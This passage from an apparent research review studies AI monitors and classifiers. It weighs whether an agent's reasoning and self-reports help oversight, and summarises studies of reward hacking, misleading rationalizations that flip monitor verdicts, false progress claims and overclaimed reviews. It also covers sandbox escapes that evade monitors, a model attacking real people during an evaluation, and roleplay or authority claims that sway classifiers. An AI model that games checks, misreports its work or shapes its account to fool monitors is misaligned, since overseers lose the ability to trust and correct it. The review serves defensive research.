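| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.425 | 0.380 | 0.405 | 0.472 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.553 | 0.494 | 0.480 | 0.498 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.498 | 0.414 | 0.381 | 0.364 |

GLM-5.2 was the best classifier overall. Giving it the full transcript instead of just the request and earlier calls raised its F1 by less than 0.02 and nearly doubled its cost, from $3.22 to $6.01 per 1,000 calls. The improvement came from fewer false alarms. Its recall fell slightly, from 0.872 to 0.862, which means it missed about four more of the roughly 380 violations.

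The same change had mixed effects on the other models, raising Nemotron's F1 by 0.09 and lowering GPT-5.4-mini's by 0.05. Four of the eight models did best when they read only the request and the proposed call. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 81% of violations with that input but only 43% when it also read the earlier calls, so even a list of past actions can make a classifier more lenient. This may be because a step outside the permitted scope looks more ordinary after a long series of similar steps.

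These figures don't isolate the effect of the agent's words. The full transcript adds the agent's reasoning and prose together with the raw tool outputs, so a benefit from one could hide harm from the other. Anthropic's comparison of inputs for auto mode has the same weakness. Caldwell and colleagues also ran each combination of model and context only once, so a difference of 0.02 is hard to distinguish from chance.

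The test also favored the full transcript because the penetration testers read all of it, including the agent's reasoning, before labelling each call. If an agent's explanation wrongly persuaded them that a call was in scope, a classifier misled by the same explanation would be marked correct. The small gain for the best model is therefore more likely to overstate than understate the value of the additional text.

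No agent in the benchmark was trying to deceive a classifier, though the tasks did tempt agents to exceed their scope. Caldwell and colleagues left resistance to manipulation for future research, and they regard their results as an upper limit on how much the additional context can safely help.

### What monitors gain from the chain of thought

Reading a model's words looks much more useful in experiments on cheating during training. In an early study from 2025, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to monitor a more capable OpenAI reasoning model while it trained on programming tasks. The model earned its reward by making a set of software tests pass, and it found two ways to do this without solving the problem. One was to end the program before all the tests had run, and the other was to raise an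 error that made the testing software skip tests.

Both tricks leave recognizable text in the code, so the researchers could find them with a simple search and count how many the monitor had caught. They compared two versions of the monitor with the same model but different inputs.

| What the monitor read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Average of the two | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
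| Tool calls and final outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Tool calls, final outputs and chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

In one case, the model noted that the tests checked only a certain function and that a real solution would be hard. It then considered rewriting a verification function so that it always returned "true". Noticing this plan in the reasoning would be easier than working out from the code that the function no longer verified anything.

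The two tricks were simple, and a current monitor might recognize both from the code alone. The search was also limited to cheating the researchers already knew about, so the 95% doesn't apply to cheating in general. However, the comparison isolates the effect of the chain of thought much better than *ScopeJudge* does, because both versions of the monitor read the same tool calls and final outputs.

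*Monitoring Monitorability*, a broader study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, supports the result. It tested OpenAI models and three models from other developers on tasks that included sabotage of a codebase, impossible programming problems and biased advice. The paper defines monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict a chosen property of a model's behavior, such as whether the model is causing harm. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model. For example, a monitor that can't read French will learn nothing from honest reasoning in French.

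Guan and colleagues avoid F1 because it changes with the frequency of misbehavior. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases. If half of all cases are violations, its F1 is 0.99. If only 1% are, half of its alarms are false and its F1 drops to 0.66, although the monitor is no worse. Guan and colleagues instead score a monitor by multiplying the share of violations it catches by the share of harmless cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0.

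On this measure, a monitor that read only the chain of thought did much better than one that read only actions and final answers. Monitors that read all three generally did best. Longer reasoning tended to be easier to monitor. The researchers could also improve results by asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the reasoning the model wrote before answering them.

The weaker monitors in both studies could read the model's final messages to its user, so the chain of thought's advantage is over actions and public statements combined. Guan and colleagues also mention a few cases from OpenAI's training runs in which text in a model's final response fooled their monitors. The model appeared to have written that text to fool the system that assigned its rewards.

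One exception was a group of tasks where the necessary tools or information were missing, and the model misbehaved by claiming that it had finished or by hiding that it couldn't. Guan and colleagues found real cases of this that monitors missed. They think this is because lying about finishing a task requires no planning, so the reasoning may contain no trace of the lie. False progress reports are therefore among the hardest declarations to detect from a chain of thought.

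All the monitors in the study were OpenAI models, which may make OpenAI's reasoning models look easier to monitor than they would be for other monitors. The monitored models date from 2025.

Several differences could explain why the full transcript added so little in *ScopeJudge* when reasoning added so much here. Anyone who has read the request can see that a tool call to a forbidden server is out of scope, so the agent's purpose matters less. Whether a change to a test file is legitimate can depend on its purpose, and cheating can be hard to spot in a large amount of code. The quality of the reasoning may also differ. More than a quarter of the transcripts in *ScopeJudge* came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and according to Guan and colleagues, developers using Claude 4 models through Anthropic's API receive only summaries of the reasoning. The classifiers may therefore have read summaries, while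 OpenAI's monitors read the original text.

### Admissions and reassurances

These studies mainly show that reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor catch misbehavior. They give less support for lowering a score when the reasoning is reassuring. In the comparison by Baker and colleagues, the monitor that read the reasoning had a slightly larger share of false alarms. They caution that precision is hard to define there, because the monitor also flagged kinds of cheating that the search didn't cover.

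Bayes' rule explains why an admission of cheating is stronger evidence than the absence of one. Suppose a model cheats in 5% of cases, and writes down a plan to cheat in half of those cases and in 0.5% of the rest. A written plan then raises the probability of cheating from 5% to 84%, while reasoning without a plan lowers it only to 2.6%. Innocent reasoning changes the probability so little because it is common whether or not the model cheats.

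The same arithmetic applies to justifications, but few harmful actions will come with an incriminating explanation, so most justifications the classifier receives will be reassuring and uninformative.

### Why reasoning can reveal more than a justification

A model's plan appears in its chain of thought because writing the plan down helps the model carry it out. According to OpenAI's *evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, the chain contains thinking that helps the model reach its final answer. A language model produces text one piece at a time, and everything it has written affects what comes next. Baker and colleagues give the example of a model that writes that a task seems hard and that it could skip some of the tests. After that sentence, code that skips the tests is a more likely continuation than a real solution.

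A model that left out the plan or wrote a false one might therefore do worse at the task, so the plan isn't cheap talk. In the game described by Hardt and colleagues, falsifying the reasoning has a cost, while falsifying a justification after the model has chosen its action has almost none.

Training also affects a model's reasoning differently from the justifications it gives a classifier. Guan and colleagues argue that if developers reward only the result, and not the style or content of the reasoning, training gives the model no incentive to conceal relevant information when it reasons. But a justification that a classifier reads before approving an action directly affects whether the model completes its task and earns its reward.

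This advantage lasts only as long as the reasoning doesn't affect the model's rewards. Baker and colleagues made a monitor's verdicts on the reasoning part of the reward, and found that too much of this training taught the model to cheat without writing down its plan. The reasoning was then closer to a justification written for the monitor. A classifier that reads the reasoning and blocks actions could create a similar pressure if developers also used it during training.

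Another reason to trust reasoning is that models have had trouble controlling it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described tests of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or write only in lowercase. The models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to comply, and then continued to fail. Telling them that a monitor would read the reasoning increased their success only slightly.

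An instruction to write in lowercase is only a rough substitute for a model's own attempt to hide something. OpenAI acknowledges this and says the ideal test would use models that naturally pursue goals their developers didn't intend. A model that can't keep its reasoning in lowercase might still be able to omit one incriminating sentence.

Reasoning can also contain bad justifications even if the model isn't writing for a monitor. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined an incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute. During a cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they might use. When the researchers recreated the situation in a simulation, the model often used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were only part of the evaluation.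 It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

A monitor that accepted this reasoning would classify the attack as harmless. But the reasoning would still help a monitor that checked it, because it shows that the model was about to attack and had a poor excuse for doing so. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behavior in models from other companies and warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder.

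### Models that need less reasoning or control it better

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended monitoring models' reasoning for signs of an intention to misbehave, but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile. It could be lost if, for example, a model became capable enough to plan a harmful action without writing anything down, or learned to control what it writes.

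In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* reported that better initial training and some changes to a model's architecture improve its ability to solve problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text produced by other models can increase its control over its reasoning. In OpenAI's March tests, however, one small open model's control fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning, so the effect seems to depend on the details. OpenAI considers both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but now expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

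AISI reached a similar conclusion in December 2026. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests of new models before their release. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

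*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, describes AISI's tests of how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out its work. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers instructed them to, although they had difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no figures on how often models leave content out without being instructed to.

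These results weaken the argument that reasoning is hard to falsify. A model that can work out a 40-minute problem silently might also be able to plan a simple deletion silently, and then write any reasoning at all. Innocent reasoning would then be almost as easy to fake as an innocent justification. Admissions would still be strong evidence, but there would be fewer of them.

Hiding the reasoning from the classifier wouldn't solve this problem, because actions are also becoming harder to interpret. In another AISI test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the least protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. An unidentified newer model succeeded in 32%.

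The 45% comes from AISI's tests of a prerelease version with its safeguards turned off. It excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The 45% doesn't show how many escapes a monitor that read the reasoning would have caught.

Developers may be able to slow the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra training stage that rewards the model when its reasoning is informative about its output. They measure this with mutual information, the average amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information is zero when the reasoning would be equally likely whatever the output, which is the same condition that makes a declaration worthless under Bayes' rule. The method doesn't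 use a monitor's verdicts, so it avoids directly rewarding the model for fooling one.

The method improved monitorability in all three tested models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had been trained to evade a monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately damaged. But the reward depends on how well the reasoning matches the output, and if an agent sincerely believes the branches are its own, its reasoning already matches its command. More informative reasoning would help a classifier identify why the agent is deleting the branches, but the classifier would still have to check whose they are.

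## What happens to verdicts when the model's account is misleading

A classifier that reads a misleading account may approve an action it would otherwise have blocked. To measure this effect, researchers have to change only the declaration *d* and keep the action *a* and the request *u* the same. Anthropic's comparison for auto mode and *ScopeJudge* both changed other inputs too. Three experiments changed or withheld only the model's account. They cover rationalizations the model may believe, false claims of progress, and descriptions that report an agent's work accurately but misstate its purpose. In all three, the monitor judged finished work, whereas auto mode and Auto-review judge an action before it runs.

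### Rationalizations that persuaded a small monitor

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, to behave in ways that its later instructions would forbid. They did this in five settings, each with about 60 test questions. In one, they rewarded the model for recommending a smaller payment now over a larger one later. The test instructions, which they call a constitution, then told it to favor the long term. In another, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests, and the constitution told it to consider the risks.

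As training went on, the models followed the constitution less often and increasingly stretched its principles to fit the answers that training had rewarded. Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, a psychology term for reasoning toward a conclusion one already wants. In one case, the model recommended the immediate payment, argued that doing so was helpful, and played down the instruction about long-term value.

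The monitor was a copy of the same small model without the extra training. It judged each answer twice, first with only the constitution and the answer, then with the model's reasoning added. Howe and Carroll counted the violations it caught the first time but approved the second time. The count rose during training in all five settings.

This is a count rather than a rate, and the models broke the constitution more often as training went on, so the monitor also had more violations to misjudge. The count also leaves out any violations that the monitor caught only after reading the reasoning, so it doesn't show whether reading it made the monitor less accurate overall. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once and reported no error bars. But the same trend in five settings is good evidence that reading a model's reasoning can lead a weak monitor to abandon a correct verdict.

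When the more capable Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite replaced the original monitor, the model's reasoning misled it in only 0 to 2 of about 60 cases, and that number didn't rise with training.

### Why sincerity doesn't help

A bad justification, such as a mistaken claim about who owns a branch, has the same effect on a classifier whether or not the model believes it.

Howe and Carroll distinguish faithful reasoning from motivated reasoning. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and motivated if the model was working toward a conclusion it already favored. Reasoning can be both, because a model may accurately record a distorted train of thought. Training a model to report its thoughts honestly would therefore not stop its motivated reasoning from misleading a monitor.

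A sincere rationalization can be harder to detect than a lie. An agent that lies to its user may write its real plan in its chain of thought, where a monitor can notice that it differs from what the agent told the user. A monitor can't find that kind of mismatch if the agent believes its own rationalization. In the branch example, an agent whose training rewarded thorough cleanups might reason that "clean up old branches" obviously includes the ones on the server, and it would then say the same in its message to the user and in any later confession.

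A monitor can also reach the wrong verdict when a model is open about a bad reason. In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints. In one case, a model wrote that it was relying on a hint in the question's metadata, and the monitor called this reasonable. More often, the monitor made the opposite error and flagged models that had kept their original answers. The team's measure of this oversensitivity reached 54.7% for Qwen3-14B.

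That monitor was also Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Its resistance to rationalizations in Howe and Carroll's work may therefore come partly from a tendency to flag a lot, which would also produce false positives.

### False claims of progress

A rationalization can contain no false statements of fact, but *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested accounts whose claims the evidence contradicted. It used 800 recorded runs by agents that shop, make bookings and look up information on websites. Nine judge models read the agent's reasoning, actions and page screenshots, and decided whether each run had completed its task. The researchers had another model rewrite the reasoning and left every action and screenshot unchanged.

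The paper calls it a false positive when a judge accepts a failed run. This report calls it a miss, because the judge should have flagged the run. False claims of progress raised the miss rate by 20 to 30 percentage points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, roughly doubling it. The table shows the increase for four judges, with and without a warning not to trust the agent's reasoning.

| Judge | Increase in misses, in points | Increase with a warning |
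|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 18 |
| Pixtral-12B | 36 | 32 |

The judges often accepted a claim without comparing it with the evidence they were given. In one run, the agent had to book a stay from March 30 but selected March 31. Gemini 2.5 Flash noticed the mistake when it read the original reasoning, but accepted the run when the reasoning instead claimed that the date was right.

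Weak image recognition explains only part of this. When the researchers replaced the screenshots with written descriptions, false claims still raised GPT-4o's miss rate by 17.5 points. Rewriting alone doesn't explain it either, because the judges were more vulnerable to false facts than to a persuasive tone. Rewrites that only made the agent sound more confident raised misses by 5 to 10 points, and those that made it sound more careful had a relatively small effect.

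When the reasoning was removed or a strong warning was added, false accounts reversed up to 30% to 40% fewer verdicts, but the share of truly successful runs that the judges recognized also fell by 10 to 20 points. Removing the reasoning lowered that share by up to 13 points even when the reasoning was honest and unaltered, with the largest drop for o4-mini. The researchers think the judges had trouble working out what some actions were for.

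For a safety classifier, the equivalent would be a rise in false positives when the agent's account is hidden, which Anthropic didn't measure in its tests of auto mode. The figure probably doesn't apply directly to safety classifiers, since recognizing a completed booking is a different task from deciding whether a user permitted a command. The nine judges also date from 2025 or earlier.

### Accurate facts with a false purpose

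A judge could in principle have caught the false claims of progress by looking at the screenshots. Shiromani and Richter (2026), in *A False Average*, studied accounts that contain nothing a checker could contradict. They used 1,095 reward hacks from a public collection of coding runs. A reward hack passes a task's automatic check without doing the intended work, like the early exits and skipped tests in Baker and colleagues' experiment.

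Most of these hacks were recognizable from the commands alone. To isolate the rest, Shiromani and Richter selected those that one monitor caught when it read the agent's reasoning but another, Claude Sonnet 4.6, missed when it read only the actions. This left 251 hacks, or 23%.

They then had a separate model change what the agent's reasoning conveyed about its intentions, and used software to confirm that every command and output stayed the same. On 209 of the 251 hacks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 96% before the change and 4% after. When instructed to look for hollow solutions, meaning ones that skip the required work, it caught 94% before and 11% after.

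Two checks support the view that the stated intent made the difference. Paraphrasing the reasoning without changing its meaning lowered detection only from 91% to 85%, though this test covered just 33 hacks. An independent judge model also rated factual claims about as accurate in the altered reasoning (0.96) as in the original (0.97). The altered accounts were misleading only about why the agent acted as it did.

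One limitation is that the model altering the reasoning could read the whole transcript, including results the agent hadn't yet seen at each step. When the model lacked that advantage, detection still fell from 92% to 12% on a sample of 50 hacks.

Altered reasoning reduced detection most for hacks that left work out. In a random sample of hacks, detection of these fell from 99% to 64%, while detection of hacks that tampered with something fell from 97% to 87%. An incomplete solution may look like an honest attempt, whereas a command that replaces a program used for testing is suspicious by itself.

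### Reading a misleading account compared with reading none

The 251 hacks are, by definition, ones that Claude Sonnet 4.6 misses when it doesn't read the reasoning. On those hacks, a misleading account removes almost all the benefit of reading, but the monitor does no worse than it would without the reasoning. The drop from 96% to 4% is therefore not a strong argument for hiding the agent's account.

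A more typical mix of hacks allows a fairer comparison. Shiromani and Richter drew 150 hacks at random from those that their first monitor had caught when it could see the original reasoning. Of these, 33 were in the group that the actions didn't reveal, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught the other 117 from the actions alone.

| What Claude Sonnet 4.6 read | Share of the 150 hacks caught |
|---|---|
| Actions only | 78% |
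| Actions and original reasoning | 98% |
| Actions and altered reasoning | 73% |

Reading the original reasoning added 20 points, while reading the altered reasoning subtracted 5 because it also led the monitor to dismiss about 8% of the hacks it could recognize from the actions.

If a share *m* of hacks comes with reasoning as misleading as this, a monitor that reads the reasoning catches 98 − 25*m* of every 100 hacks. It catches more than the blind monitor, which catches 78, as long as *m* is below 0.8. The true break-even point is probably lower, because the sample included only hacks that a monitor had already caught with the help of their original reasoning. The calculation also ignores false positives, which may differ between the two monitors.

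Taking the higher of the two monitors' scores would block whatever either one flags. This would avoid the 5-point loss, but it can't catch the hacks that were detectable only from honest reasoning. When Shiromani and Richter combined the two scores, they caught at most 1% of those hacks once the reasoning was misleading.

### Warnings, instructions and outside information

Shiromani and Richter then tried giving the monitor better instructions or more information. The table shows the share of hacks the monitor caught, measured on 100 to 251 of those that the actions didn't reveal.

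| What the monitor received | Original reasoning | Altered reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 95% | 3% |
| Instructions to look for hollow solutions | 94% | 10% |
| Instructions to compare the reasoning with the commands and outputs | 95% | 5% |
| Instructions to ignore the reasoning and judge the actions | 88% | 4% |
| Two examples of altered reasoning | 89% | 20% |
| A correct solution to the same task | – | 48% |

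Comparing the reasoning with the commands failed because the two didn't contradict each other on the facts. This confirms the main objection to checking declarations, which is that a log doesn't record why an agent acted.

The monitor was told to ignore the reasoning, but its average suspicion still fell from 0.84 with the original reasoning to 0.14 with the altered version, even though the actions were identical. A designer who wants a blind classifier therefore can't rely on such an instruction and has to delete the model's reasoning before the classifier reads it, as Claude Code does.

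Only a correct solution to the same task helped the monitor much. The solution comes from outside the transcript and gives the monitor something to compare the agent's work with. Even with it, the monitor missed about half of the hacks. Shiromani and Richter suggest that reliable detection may require software that tests the work independently, rather than a model that compares two texts.

A document's type can mislead in a similar way. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a deliberately one-sided test at Anthropic in which harmful training data could pass screening, mostly as fiction and role-play.

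### From constructed accounts to live agents

These experiments show how a misleading account affects a verdict. The risk in ordinary use also depends on how often agents write such accounts, and how often their actions are ambiguous enough for the account to influence the verdict.

Shiromani and Richter tested this with live agents based on Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek. They told the agents to cheat on 27 coding tasks and to describe their work innocently, which produced 127 hollow solutions. They set a monitor's threshold using each agent's honest work, and it caught all 127. After they altered the reasoning in the same way as before, the monitor still caught all 111 hacks that were clearly visible in the actions and 13 of the other 16.

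The effect was much smaller than in the main experiment, for two reasons. The agents' commands usually revealed the cheating, so few cases depended on the account. The thresholds were also very sensitive, because the monitor scored honest work close to zero. They flagged 8% of the honest solutions by Claude Opus and DeepSeek, and 26% of those by GPT-5.4. With the less sensitive threshold from the main experiment, the monitor caught only 8 of the 16 ambiguous hacks before the change and 5 after it.

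The live results make it unlikely that a current agent, only told to sound innocent, would reduce detection to 4%. But 16 ambiguous cases from one type of task are too few to estimate a rate. The agents also received no feedback from the monitor, and Baker and colleagues found that training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide its plans.

*Gaming the Judge* includes a smaller live test of two agents based on GPT-5-mini on 50 web tasks. Their instructions differed only in how to describe problems, and they succeeded about equally often. For the agent that described its work confidently, the success rate based on GPT-4o's verdicts was 22.9 points above the true rate.

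### Misleading reports that nobody asked for

In all of these experiments, someone arranged for the model's account to mislead, but agents also misreport their work unprompted. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 current models on ordinary review tasks, such as checking a billing service for security problems. The files fit within each model's memory, and the agents were asked to say how they had scoped their reviews.

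The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. This measure is lenient, since reading one distinctive line was enough for a file to count as read. In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, the final report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or failed to mention the unread files. In total, 622 of 1,140 runs (55%) ended with a misleading report.

The false claims hid failures to find defects. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58% of those the researchers had planted, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. More capable models in the same family were about as likely to mislead as less capable ones.

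Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding, partly because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behavior, so the 55% doesn't describe agents' work in general. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions from real use. According to Smyth and colleagues, inaccurate reports by agents about their own work made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes it identified, which doesn't show how often such reports occur per session.

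False claims of progress misled the judges most in *Gaming the Judge*, and ordinary agents also make them unprompted, so many of the progress messages a classifier reads will probably be wrong. These claims are among the easiest to check because the log of tool calls records which files the agent opened. Smyth and colleagues used that log to identify the gaps.

Removing the misleading text may help less than the constructed experiments suggest. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied unaltered conversations in which customer-service agents told users a task was done when the database showed otherwise. Five judge models tried to tell these false successes from real ones, scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.58 with the whole conversation, 0.64 without the agent's closing message, and 0.61 without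 any of the agent's prose. The test included only about 200 such conversations, so these differences could be due to chance.

The judges seemed to respond to confident language. Among conversations where the task had failed, they rated those ending with a claim of success as more complete than those ending with an admission of failure. But they did little better without the agent's words, so they must also have had trouble telling from the tool outputs whether the task was done. A classifier that doesn't see the agent's words would still approve much of what it should block if it had the same weakness.

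Advani also trained a simple statistical detector on conversations with known outcomes. When the detector and the best judge each flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, the detector found 72% of the false successes and the judge found 13%. Half of the detector's alarms were false, and it did much worse on a kind of customer service it hadn't been trained on.

### Whether stronger monitors solve the problem

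Some of this evidence suggests that misleading accounts are mainly a problem for weak monitors. Howe and Carroll found that almost none of the rationalizations that misled a small monitor also misled a more capable one. In *Gaming the Judge*, false claims increased misses much less for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 than for GPT-4o.

Greater capability seems to help a monitor most when it already has the evidence it needs to reject the model's account. In Howe and Carroll's work, the monitor could compare the answer with written instructions, and in *Gaming the Judge*, it could look at the screenshots. A more capable monitor makes these comparisons more reliably.

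The monitors in Shiromani and Richter's work were newer and more capable, but they did badly because the transcript didn't contain the fact they needed. On 96 hacks by an agent based on Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 caught 58% with the original reasoning and 5% with the altered version. If an honest attempt and a hack could produce the same commands and outputs, and differ only in a purpose that the agent misstates, a more capable monitor has no further evidence to find. It may recognize more hacks from the commands, which would leave fewer in this ambiguous group. When Shiromani and Richter varied the actions-only monitor and its sensitivity, the group ranged from 10% to 44% of all hacks. Within it, misleading reasoning still lowered detection by 82 to 94 percentage points.

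Cost is another obstacle, because a company that checks every action may only be able to afford a small monitor. It could have the small monitor pass suspicious cases to a larger one, but Howe and Carroll point out that a small monitor that has accepted a rationalization won't flag the case as suspicious. The larger monitor then never receives the case, so its resistance to rationalizations doesn't help.

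This problem doesn't arise if the first stage never reads the model's account, as in auto mode. A first stage could also measure the monitored model's internal activations instead of reading its words. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) found that simple probes of a model's activations at the end of its reasoning detected rationalization better than GPT-5-nano did by reading the text.

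## What jailbreak research shows about claims of role and context

Users can also make misleading claims. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks hide the request in code or a cipher. Others leave it readable and add a claim, such as that the user is a doctor, teaches a class, is writing a novel or has permission. The model usually can't verify such a claim from the conversation, so it faces the same problem as a classifier reading a declaration.

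Zeng and colleagues (2024) catalogued persuasion techniques and used them to write prompts that made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, points out that this study and others like it measured only the answering model. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 also measure separate classifiers. This newer work also shows that some models refuse more often when users explain themselves.

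### Effects on the model's answer

Gringras (2026), in *IatroBench*, tested how a professional role affects a model's answers. He presented 22 medical cases twice, once as a question from a patient and once as a consultation from a doctor. In one case, a patient has taken a sedative for three years, has ten days of pills left, and can't find a doctor to prescribe more. In all five graded replies to the patient, Claude Opus refused to give a schedule for tapering off the drug. When a psychiatrist asked about the same case, it gave a schedule in all five.

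Gringras scored how much important information each reply left out, from 0 to 4. All five models he could compare left out more for patients than for doctors, by 0.38 points on average. The difference was 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.36) when scored by a second judge model, whose scores he checked against physicians' scores. The two versions of each case also differed in wording and clinical detail, so the doctor's credential accounts for only part of the gap. The size of the gap is especially uncertain for Claude Opus, which graded its own replies in the first scoring and showed a difference of only 0.06 in the second.

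Stating a teaching purpose can have a much larger effect. *DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) asked four models to reply to 80 claims using a fallacy, such as attacking the speaker or changing the subject. It framed the requests in seven ways and collected 23,990 replies. The table shows how often two of the models refused under four of these framings.

| How the user presented the request | Claude Opus 4.7 refused | GPT-5.5 refused |
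|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 37.6% | 32.8% |
| Debate coach making examples for students | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Political campaign | 85.2% | 100.0% |
| Stated intent to manipulate | 66.2% | 99.9% |

The other two models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, almost never refused under any of these framings. The teaching purpose also changed what the models wrote, with 89% to 99% of the replies to the debate coach naming the fallacy they contained. That label is useful to a teacher, but someone who wanted to manipulate people with the reply would have to delete it. Kanke's framings changed the user's role and the format of the reply along with the purpose, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the purpose. The requests were also mild compared with most jailbreaks.

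In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) tested models from three families on the same harmful requests with and without a roleplay frame, which consisted of a persona, a scenario and instructions for the reply. They found that the frame can turn a refusal into harmful compliance. The fictional setting may account for only part of this, since each component's effect depended on which others were present.

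Chowdhury and colleagues also measured the models' internal activations. While a model read the request, its activations still differed strongly between harmful requests and matched harmless ones. The difference weakened when the answer began, and reversing selected internal changes restored the refusal. Roleplay therefore seems to leave much of the model's recognition of harm intact but weaken the link between that recognition and refusal.

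Claims of authority affect how models respond even to harmless instructions. *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in Large Language Model Instructions* (2026) attached a claim of status to one instruction and measured how often five open models followed it. The models followed it about 62% of the time on average, compared with 26% when meaningless filler text replaced the claim. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), agents' compliance with a rule collapsed when a manager claimed to authorize an exemption.

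### Effects on a separate classifier

A classifier might resist these claims better than the answering model, because its only task is to judge. In *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026) compared judging with answering, using the same eight models and 1,350 requests about scientific research. The models recognized 91% of the most disguised improper requests when asked whether helping would involve misconduct, but refused only 33% of them when asked to do the work. However, when judging, the models also labeled about a quarter of the legitimate requests as misconduct.

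Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, measured how a stated purpose affects a classifier. They took 300 harmful replies and added a sentence presenting each one as university course material, leaving the original words unchanged. Llama Guard 4 changed 34 of its 277 correct "unsafe" verdicts (12.3%) to "safe". GPT-4o-mini changed 1.0% and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b changed 0.3%. Llama Guard 4 made nearly all of the same errors on each of three repeated runs, so a majority vote across those runs would not have helped. Its error rate was highest for replies about privacy and disinformation, and it made no such errors on malware or hacking.

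Presenting text as a story can have a larger effect. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), a language model rewrote other models' replies in a narrative style. New human annotators gave the stories the same safety labels as the originals, but the rewriting raised the miss rates of three classifiers by 24, 20 and 12 percentage points. A fourth, Llama Guard, became slightly stricter. Fictional narratives and personas also appear among the harmful prompts that *GLiGuard* missed. Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* that filters based on 11 models let through about half of the harmful requests presented as novel-writing or staff training.

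*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) tested how 11 monitors respond to claims of permission. Hu wrote 40 risky requests that would be acceptable only with authorization, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a company dashboard. Each came with a note that didn't mention authorization, said it existed but was unverified, said only that it existed, or said it was verified. The table shows how often four of the monitors approved the requests.

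| Monitor | No claim | Claim marked unverified | Claim without a marking | Claim marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |

These monitors treated a bare claim almost the same as a verified one. A note saying the authorization was unverified made them more careful, but most of the other seven still usually approved the requests. Hu then added similar claims to harmful requests from two existing benchmarks and gave the requests to nine open models. Average approval rose from 16% to 30% on one benchmark and from 53% to 74% on the other. Most of these monitors are small, so a leading model might do better.

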